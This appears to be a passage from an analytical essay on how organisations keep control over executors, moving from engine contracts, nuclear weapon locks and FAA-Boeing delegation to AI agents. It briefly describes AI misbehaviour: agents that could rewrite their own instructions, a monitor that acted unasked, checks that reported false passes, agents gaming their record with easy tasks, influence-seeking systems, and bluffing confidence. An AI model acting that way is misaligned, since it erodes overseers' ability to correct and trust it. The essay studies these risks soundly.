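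The two companies then competed every year from 1984 to 1994, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). *The Air Force and the Great Engine War*, an admiring history written soon after the first round, describes Pratt's opening bid as all or nothing. If the Air Force bought even one engine from GE, Pratt's warranty would cost about three times what the Air Force expected to spend on the engines in service. GE's warranty got cheaper as its share fell. The Air Force gave GE 120 of the 160 engines and Pratt 40, mainly to keep Pratt in the contest. Pratt then cut its warranty prices and improved its offer, and a year later won 46% of the order.

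The savings depend on the baseline. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) cites Air Force documents reporting that the first four years cost 21% less than originally estimated, including nearly 30% less for engine purchases. In *Analysis of the JSF Engine Competition*, Woolsey, Balaban and colleagues (2012) compared prices with their projection of what a single supplier would have charged. They found savings of 11 to 18% on purchases in two engine competitions, before subtracting the cost of a second supplier. Their figures are probably the better guide, because an original estimate can be too high for reasons unrelated to competition. They agree with GAO that the government also got better terms and more cooperation.

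A second supplier means two sets of spare parts and repair facilities, and each company builds fewer engines to learn from. When the Pentagon considered a second engine for the F-35, GAO estimated the extra cost at $3.6 to $4.5 billion and thought savings of 10 to 12% would repay it. Woolsey and colleagues included more of the support costs and estimated $8.8 billion, which would have taken savings of 18% on purchases and support combined to repay. The second engine was cancelled in 2011, leaving Pratt as the only supplier. GAO found in 2025 that the F-35's engines still didn't meet the contract's specifications, but nobody can say whether a rival would have done better.

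Conditions also favored the 1980s competition. Both companies adapted existing engines, so the technical risk was low. The Air Force had an experienced engine office that knew both firms well, and it expected to buy thousands of engines. One official told Congress that having two sources for an order of 50 would make little sense. In-house competence also mattered after the contracts were signed. Airlines often have an office just for warranty claims, but the Air Force had none, and according to the history, it probably lacked the people to use the rights it had won.

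Competition made Pratt more responsive while it lasted. In August 2026 the Air Force was again looking for new engines, and perhaps new manufacturers, for versions of the same two fighters. It complained of production delays and poor quality, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force jet engine manufacturing plagued by significant challenges* (2026).

### Three contractors for the Army

The Army tried a similar remedy after its trouble with KBR in Iraq. The general who had put off enforcing the payment rule in 2004 directed that several contractors compete for each job under the next contract, LOGCAP IV. The Department of Defense Inspector General expected this to make important contract terms easier to enforce, because the Army would no longer rely on one company.

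The Army took a long time to bring in companies other than KBR. It chose DynCorp, Fluor and KBR in June 2007, but losing bidders protested successfully and it had to reopen the competition, according to the Congressional Research Service (2008). In April 2008 it chose the same three companies again. Fluor received the first order to provide services, in Afghanistan, that September, four years after the dispute over KBR's payments. When work in Kuwait was due to change hands, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Transition Planning for the Logistics Civil Augmentation Program IV Contract* (2009) found weaknesses in planning, cost control and the oversight of property.

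In Iraq, the U.S. Army kept KBR for base services such as food, laundry and water. It said that a handover couldn't finish before February 2011, even if nobody protested, and that its troops were due to leave by that December. Commanders feared that changing contractors while closing or transferring 139 bases would disrupt operations. They may well have been right, but work is also hardest to hand to a new contractor when so little time remains.

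The Army still expected about 76% of the contracted work in the wider region to move to LOGCAP IV. Competition therefore gave the Army more choice over new work than over the work KBR already did. It is less clear whether competition also lowered prices. The Army said in advance that competition would control costs, but a fair test would compare similar services in similar places, and conditions in Afghanistan and Iraq were very different.

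### Rights to leave

A customer can also gain bargaining power without paying a second supplier if the law makes it easier to leave the first. The EU's Data Act has applied to cloud computing and online software since September 2025. Customers can't be required to give more than two months' notice before they start to switch, and the provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible. Providers can charge only what the switch costs them, and from January 2027 they can't charge for it.

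This lowers one part of the switching cost. In early 2024, soon after the Act became law, Google, Amazon and Microsoft stopped charging departing customers to move their data out, although British regulators were also investigating them at the time. Removing these charges won't necessarily lead more customers to leave, because they still have to rebuild connections, retrain staff and test the new system, and the Act doesn't entitle them to the provider's trade secrets.

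The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act deals more directly with a sudden halt. Since January 2025, banks and other financial firms have needed exit plans for IT services that support their critical or important functions. They must identify alternatives and must test and review the plans. Their contracts must also provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps working.

It is too early to judge how well this works. The Army's experience is a reason for caution, because it renewed KBR's contract each year without the contingency plan that Pentagon rules required. Even a good plan may fail if many customers have to switch at once. Many banks probably name the same two or three large cloud companies as alternatives, and those companies might not have room for all of a failed rival's customers in the same week.

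### Checking a sample

A principal who can't review every decision can still learn a lot from a random sample. If a share q of decisions is bad, the chance that n random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 1% of decisions are bad, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample size needed hardly depends on the total number of decisions, so 300 checks would be enough for 30,000 claims or three million. An insurer that pays 8,000 claims a month could check 300 of them in 15 hours, at three minutes each, while reviewing them all would take 400 hours.

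The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every bad decision she sees. If she recognises only some, the effective share of bad decisions in the formula falls in proportion.

| Share of decisions that are bad | She recognises all of them | She recognises half | She recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 78% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 14% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 1.5% | 0.6% |

An auditor who recognises one bad decision in five would need about 1,500 checks to get back to a 95% chance of catching at least one. Giving her more time for each file may be more efficient. If she recognises none of them, no number of checks will help, so sampling can't replace in-house competence.

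The bottom row matters when a rare fault could ruin the company. Three hundred checks will almost certainly miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 decisions. Random samples are good at finding common errors, but to catch rare and costly ones, the insurer should also check every payment above a certain size.

Someone other than the executor must draw the sample and have direct access to the records. A deputy who knows which timetables the head will examine can take more care over those. The Post Office couldn't audit Horizon freely while it had to ask Fujitsu for the data. Sampling also finds errors only after they happen, so it can show that 1% of last month's payments were wrong but can't recover the money.

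### Applying this to AI agents

The closest equivalent to an intelligent customer is probably an organisation with its own test set, meaning cases for which its staff have already worked out the right answers. The insurer could have two experienced employees decide 1,000 old claims separately. At 20 minutes a claim and £30 an hour each, this would cost about £20,000. Where the two disagree, the insurer learns that its own rules are unclear and that the AI agent may not be at fault. It can then use the same cases to judge a new model, compare suppliers or check whether an update has changed anything.

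A test set goes out of date as claims change. It can also leak, because the company whose computers run the model can see every question sent to it. The insurer should therefore hold back some cases for its most important choices. It also needs somebody to maintain the tests. According to the UK government's review, the environment department has no standing team for AI and data science, so it outsources AI development and then has trouble using the results.

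The people who write the tests need to stay in practice. Suppose the insurer picks 5% of its 400 daily claims at random and has staff handle them without AI. If a person costs £40 a claim and an agent £2, this adds £760 a day, or about £190,000 over 250 working days, to the £200,000 a year that the agents would cost alone. The total is still less than a tenth of what the insurer paid when people did everything, but a manager who sees only this year's budget will notice that half of it goes on 5% of the work. If the agents also process those 20 claims, without their decisions taking effect, the insurer can keep comparing their decisions with the staff's. Nobody knows whether 20 claims a day is enough practice, and the three or four people handling them couldn't take over the other 380 in an emergency.

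Adding a second model from another developer costs much less than adding a second jet engine, because the developer has already paid to build the model and the insurer pays mainly to connect and test it. But two models may be a weaker check on each other than two firms. GE designed its engine to avoid the known faults of Pratt's and had good reason to point them out. Two language models may have learned from much of the same text and similar human feedback, so they can make the same error on a claim. Their developers compete for customers, but neither loses business when both models make the same mistake and nobody notices.

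Different firms' models can share errors too, and the insurer can measure the overlap. Suppose each model gets 50 of the 1,000 test cases wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would fail on only two or three cases. But if they give the same wrong answer on 30, the second model can expose at most 20 of the first one's 50 mistakes. The models' agreement would hide the other 30, so the insurer should draw part of its audit sample from claims on which they agree.

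Renting the same model from two cloud companies gives even less protection against errors. The US Navy did something similar in the 1980s, when it had Pratt build another fighter engine to GE's design. GAO reports that this made the contractors somewhat more responsive but gave the Navy no competition between designs. With two hosts, the insurer could keep using the model if one stopped service, but the model would make the same mistakes on both.

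A backup is useful in an emergency only if somebody has tried it. In the earlier example, a halt would cost the insurer £1 million if it needed 20 days to test a replacement. If the insurer tested its backup every few months and practised the switch, it might need only two days and lose £100,000. Better still, it could give the backup supplier a tenth of its real claims all year, much as the Air Force kept Pratt in business by giving it a quarter of the first order. The insurer would then know how the backup performs on live work and could move more claims to it without starting a new project.

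All of this suits large organisations better than small ones. A single school can't justify two timetabling systems or keep a spare expert for a job that comes up once a year. But twenty schools might share a set of test timetables and one experienced timetabler, as long as he doesn't work for the company that sells them the software.

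## Reserving decisions and taking authority back

A principal who can't check all the work can still reserve a few decisions, using a rule or a physical barrier to stop the executor from making them alone. The head teacher, for example, could let a company build and run her timetable but insist on approving any change during term. She then has to recognise the decisions she kept when they come up. She could also hand a decision over and keep the right to take it back, but somebody at the school has to be able to make that decision when she does.

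### Locks on nuclear weapons

In late 1960, Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, joined members of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy on a tour of NATO bases in Europe where the United States kept nuclear weapons. In West Germany he saw German fighter-bombers loaded with American bombs and ready for take-off. American law required the United States to keep custody of the bombs. *Harold M. Agnew* (Garwin, 2015) reports that in practice this meant one American soldier with an automatic rifle stood at the end of the runway, ready to shoot if an armed aircraft tried to leave.

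Agnew asked the sentry what he would do if the German pilots ran to their planes without permission. The soldier wasn't sure, so Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) takes this story from an interview Agnew gave many years later, so the details may be unreliable. But the inspectors had other reasons to worry. According to a 1965 press report, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, they found the American commander in Paris relying on commercial telephone lines to control warheads assigned to units in Italy and elsewhere.

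The subcommittee's report to the president recommended electronic devices, as members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy later reminded a general. John F. Kennedy, who took office in January 1961, wondered whether control of the weapons "actually conformed to law", according to the National Security Archive. He and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons to the allies until there were plans to install locks.

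Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) covered every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those held by American troops. The main type of lock kept the weapon from working until somebody entered a number. A German crew could keep the aircraft, the bomb and the skill to deliver it, but would need the number from an American headquarters. Garwin says too many wrong guesses would disable the weapon until a factory rebuilt it.

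The military disliked the idea of locks on nuclear weapons, and particularly the first name for them, "preventive action link". Changing "preventive" to "permissive" overcame much of the opposition. One Air Force commander also realised that with locks he could deploy his weapons more widely, because reserving the decision to use them made it safer to delegate everything else.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, acknowledged the locks' limits in an attached memo. A lock might be meant to stop one deranged person, to satisfy the law on American control, to prevent unauthorised use by troops in a crisis, or to make a weapon useless to anyone who seized it. Wiesner expected the available locks to give probably decisive protection against a deranged person and to deter troops from acting without orders. They couldn't fully protect a stolen weapon unless the weapon also destroyed itself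 when tampered with. The plan provided no lock for the small Davy Crockett missile.

The memo also pointed out that any level of command could hold the number. If necessary, the American officer guarding the weapon could have it, which would return control to where it had been before the locks. Whether the lock reserved control for a higher level of command, and for which one, therefore depended on an administrative decision about who knew the number.

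In an extreme case, the lock on the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, may have failed to reserve the launch decision for anyone above the crew. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that until 1977 crews had to set the unlocking panel to eight zeros before they could fire, and that they all knew this. The US Air Force told Congress that no such code had ever been used, but Blair (2015) stood by the claim. His experience in the launch centres gives his account some weight, but his word against an official denial doesn't settle the matter.

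### Authority given in advance

A lock creates the opposite danger if nobody with the right to decide can be reached. Dwight Eisenhower, Kennedy's predecessor, had prepared for this by authorising a few top commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), commanders still had such instructions in the early 1960s.

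Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, describes how carefully Eisenhower limited these instructions. Only six or seven commanders were to read them. The instructions applied to a major attack on American territory or forces when there was no time or no way to consult the president, and they lapsed as soon as somebody could reach him or his successor. Eisenhower went through the drafts himself because he didn't want anyone to assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought extending the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out".

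This was delegation, not drift, since the president chose it and set its terms. But it left a lot to the commanders' judgement. The instructions didn't clearly separate nuclear from conventional attacks, so the commander in Europe could have answered an overwhelming conventional invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons. He would also have decided whether the attack was major and whether he could still reach Washington. An emergency exception limits executors much less if they decide when there is an emergency.

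The locks solved a narrow problem well. They didn't depend on in-house competence or constant supervision, so they worked even if nobody in Washington could fly the aircraft or was watching the base. They could do this because using a nuclear weapon is a single act that an engineer can block. But the locks didn't improve the president's judgement. If his officers reported an attack and gave him two options and ten minutes, they would still have had a great deal of real authority over his answer.

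### Work that only officials may do

Most decisions can't be reserved with a physical lock, so governments reserve them by law. The United States defines "inherently governmental functions" as those so closely tied to the public interest that only federal employees may perform them. These include commanding troops in combat, conducting foreign policy and awarding contracts. Contractors may usually still gather information and draft documents for these decisions.

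This leaves the same opening as the deputy's finished timetable. The government's procurement policy office tried to close it in September 2011 with Policy Letter 11-01. Under the letter, a contractor has gone too far if its work is so extensive, or so close to the final product, that it effectively pre-empts the official's decision. Few rules are aimed so directly at stopping real authority from moving while formal authority stays put. The rule is hard to enforce, though, because a signature on an unchanged draft doesn't show whether the official judged it independently.

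A month earlier, the Commission on Wartime Contracting, which Congress had set up to study wartime contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan, criticized the rule in its final report, *Transforming Wartime Contracting*. It found that "inherently governmental functions" gave agencies little useful guidance in a war. If the law allowed agencies to use a contractor, they tended to hire one by default, partly because they no longer had enough staff of their own, and often without asking whether it was wise.

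The rule could miss important decisions, as it did with armed security. The State Department could hire private guards to protect its diplomats because guarding a convoy isn't commanding troops in combat. In September 2007, Blackwater guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Nisour Square in Baghdad, causing a crisis between the U.S. and Iraqi governments. Officials had kept the right to conduct foreign policy, but contractors' decisions about when to shoot greatly affected it.

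The Commission recommended that agencies also consider the risks of using contractors for a particular job, including risks to the mission and to the government's own ability to do the work. This is more sensible than relying on a list of job titles, but it gives officials more discretion, and an understaffed agency has a reason to rate the risk as low. The Commission estimated that waste and fraud had cost between $31 billion and $60 billion. Most of the estimate concerns bad planning and oversight in general, so it doesn't measure the harm from letting contractors make decisions that officials should have kept.

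### Police patrols and fire alarms

Somebody also has to notice when an executor oversteps. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways a legislature can detect overstepping. In a "police patrol", it looks for violations itself through audits, inspections and hearings. With a "fire alarm", it gives citizens and interest groups the right to see information, object and go to court, and waits for them to complain. The insurer's random audit of 300 claims is a police patrol, and its appeals desk is a fire alarm.

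McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was sensible to prefer fire alarms to police patrols. A patrol spends most of its time on decisions nobody objects to and still misses many that cause complaints. With an alarm, the people who complain do much of the monitoring, and politicians get the credit for helping them. Congress could therefore look inattentive and still have considerable control. Weingast and Moran argued something close to this about the Federal Trade Commission.

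*Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (Steven Balla, 1998) tested whether one such procedure keeps an agency in line with the legislature. Congress had changed how Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, paid doctors, because it wanted to move money from surgeons and other specialists towards primary care. The agency in charge published a draft of the new fees and invited comments. If the comment procedure had worked as political control, the agency should have been more receptive to the doctors Congress meant to help, but Balla found that it wasn't. This was one decision by one agency, and Congress had other ways to influence it. Still, along with Woods's survey of state administrators, it suggests that a right to be heard doesn't reliably bring an agency back to what the legislature wanted.

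Fire alarms also work only if the people harmed know about it. Suppose the insurer's AI agents wrongly reject 100 claims and overpay another 100. Perhaps 30 of the rejected customers appeal, while none of the overpaid ones says anything. From the complaints it received, the insurer's agents would seem too strict. If it loosened their instructions in response, it would overpay more people and hear less about its mistakes.

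Customers may also fail to appeal because they don't know the rejection was wrong or can't afford to fight it. The Dutch student grant system reduced the cost by letting applicants appeal without a lawyer. Someone independent also has to review complaints. Subpostmasters complained about Horizon for years, but the Post Office judged their complaints largely by the system's output and what its supplier said.

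AI could make complaining easier, since a customer's AI assistant could spot a mistake and write the appeal. It could also produce so many appeals that the insurer has another AI system read them. The appeals would then pass only between AI systems, and people at the insurer might not learn of the mistakes.

### How the FAA took powers back from Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let aircraft manufacturers' employees do some of its certification work. By law, it can withdraw this authority at any time and for any reason it considers appropriate, which on paper is a stronger right than most principals have.

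Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after receiving faulty sensor data. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, examined the aircraft's certification and concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had about 45 staff, while around 1,500 Boeing employees worked in the company's delegated certification unit.

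The FAA could not easily take all this work back. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing so across the industry would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Elwell was defending the system, so the estimate may be high, but even half of it would have made taking back all the work impractical. As in contingent delegation, the principal could step in only at great expense, and here the expense had grown as the FAA delegated more work.

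In November 2019 the FAA took back a smaller power, announcing that only its own inspectors would issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft. Every new aircraft needs its own certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. In 2022 the FAA did the same for the 787 after finding production faults. It could do this because it still had people who could inspect a finished aircraft. But the 737 MAX crashes had come from a bad design, so checking that each aircraft matched its design would not have prevented them. Congress dealt with design separately in a December 2020 law that tightened the FAA's control over what it could delegate and whom manufacturers could appoint to do the work.

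Inspecting finished aircraft didn't catch every production fault. In January 2024 a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts that held it in place. By then the FAA had been issuing the certificates for new MAX aircraft itself for more than four years. But when an inspector saw the finished aircraft, the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts belonged. The important decision had been made before the FAA's final one, when somebody closed up the panel. After the accident, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month and put more inspectors in the factory.

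The FAA has gradually returned authority to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's general certification authority for three years. From 29 September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA said this would free its inspectors to watch production more closely, which seems a better use of their time after the Alaska Airlines accident. In October it raised the 737 MAX production limit to 42 a month.

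Alternating weeks has two advantages over returning the whole job to Boeing. The FAA's inspectors stay in practice, so the FAA can take back the other weeks without hiring anyone. The FAA can also compare its inspectors' findings with those of Boeing's staff. If the inspectors keep finding more faults and the aircraft are otherwise similar, Boeing's staff are probably missing some.

### Keeping two decisions from a coding agent

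An organisation that uses AI agents can reserve decisions in much the same ways. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman with no formal training in software engineering who used AI agents to build a system for a healthcare business. The system handled scheduling, payroll and help with clinical notes. She couldn't have written it herself, and she couldn't realistically read all the code. One agent wrote the code and separate agents reviewed it.

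She kept two decisions for herself. She decided what went into the live system, and approved each change only after trying it in a private copy. She also decided which lessons became permanent when the agents suggested some for future sessions. This second decision mattered because each new session began with the agent rereading the project's rules, so whoever controlled those rules had a say in all the later work. If lessons had not needed her approval, the agents could gradually have rewritten their own instructions.

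Her approval worked best for things she could see. She could open a page and see whether it did what she wanted, but she couldn't see whether a backup was usable. For that she relied on automated checks, and several of them misled her. Some backup monitors confirmed that a step had run but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running, and nothing reported the failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had produced a result. If 10 of 100 checks never ran and the other 90 passed, such a report would show 100%.

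The most disruptive failure came from a monitor that could act by itself. It mistook a long-running job for a broken one and repeatedly tried to repair it. The operator had added the monitor to help her supervise, but its power to repair jobs made it another executor, much like the payment officials in Punjab who could hold up a purchase.

She responded by distrusting tests that had never failed, and had faults put back to see whether the tests would catch them. Ferris and Bonilla also compared her checks with four outside security standards that she hadn't used in building them, and found that they covered 69 of 84 items. That is respectable for somebody without training, but it doesn't establish that the system was secure. The study covers one person and one project, with no comparison to a project run differently, and she had helped design the arrangements she described. It does show that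 a person can keep a real veto over work she couldn't do herself, as long as she can try out the result. Where she had only the agents' evidence, her approval risked becoming a formality.

### Authority that grows and shrinks

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind researchers, proposes rules for much larger systems, in which AI agents pass work on to other agents. An agent's authority would depend on the stakes and on how easily its actions could be undone. It could have standing permission for routine, reversible work. For something like changing a medical system, it would get permission only for that task and only while the task lasted, with a person's approval where appropriate.

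An agent that hands part of its job to another could pass on only the permissions needed for that part. Suppose the insurer's main agent is allowed to read claims, write to customers and make payments. If it asks a second agent to summarise a medical report, the second agent should be able to read that one report and do nothing else. Otherwise, every agent added to the chain could also make payments.

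Another problem is that the person at the start of a long chain can't be expected to know what the fifth agent is doing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest fixed points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further along or stop and ask a person for fresh authority. Only the second option returns the decision to the principal. Liability may compensate the customer for a bad decision, but the agents still make it.

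The proposal would also let agents earn more freedom through a good record, and would cancel their permissions throughout the chain if their record suddenly worsened. This is sensible when the record is informative, but an agent could build a good one by accepting only easy tasks, as the paper acknowledges. Christiano's influence-seeking systems would also behave well as long as that brought them more authority. Cancelling an agent's permissions stops it but doesn't provide anyone to take over its work. The paper describes a design without testing it, so it provides no evidence of how often people would use these powers.

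Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, models a more gradual kind of recall. The organisation keeps a second source of recommendations that it has checked independently, and follows a mixture of the two:

decision = w × AI's recommendation + (1 − w) × checked recommendation

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the AI's share of authority. If the AI proposes setting aside £1,000 for a claim, the insurer's older method gives £600, and w is 0.25, the insurer sets aside £700. The weight rises as evidence about the AI's accuracy improves and falls as that evidence worsens. The AI's stated confidence isn't enough to raise it, which is wise given how readily Arghal and colleagues' model bluffed.

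Dixon compared this approach with five simpler ones in simulations. When the AI was consistently poor, a simple rule that moved straight back towards the checked method did best. The adaptive approach did better when the AI was fragile, improving or good. These results depend on the simulated conditions and on how Dixon scored success. The adaptive approach also needs decisions that an organisation can average. An insurer can set aside an amount between two estimates, but it must either accuse a customer of fraud or not. The organisation also has to keep the checked method in working order, which takes money and skilled people even in years when w is close to 1.

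### Naming who is responsible

Reserving a decision for "the team" may mean nobody makes it. Tomašev and colleagues want each agent to have a defined role, with a permanent record of who delegated what to whom, so that people can trace a failure to its source. The record would help an auditor after a failure, but it wouldn't give anyone the power to prevent one. If the insurer wants a person to decide on unusually large claims, it has to name an employee and make the agents wait for her answer.

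Naming someone can also go wrong. The paper warns against a "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation puts people without meaningful control into the chain only to take the blame. The insurer's employee would be in that position if she could comment on a payment but not stop it, or if the agents sent her more requests than she could consider. Tomašev and colleagues would let low-stakes or predictable work proceed without interruption, and require her to give reasons or step in when a case is uncertain. But if the agents decide which cases are uncertain, they also decide how many cases reach her.

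For some kinds of work, such as payments and health data, the paper also proposes compulsory checks that nobody could skip to save time or money. A rule like this would stop the insurer's managers, as well as its agents, from quietly dropping the employee's review. It would be easiest to introduce before the agents start work. Once thousands of customers expect payment within minutes, a new check would cause delays and complaints, and whoever proposes it would probably face much more pressure to back down.
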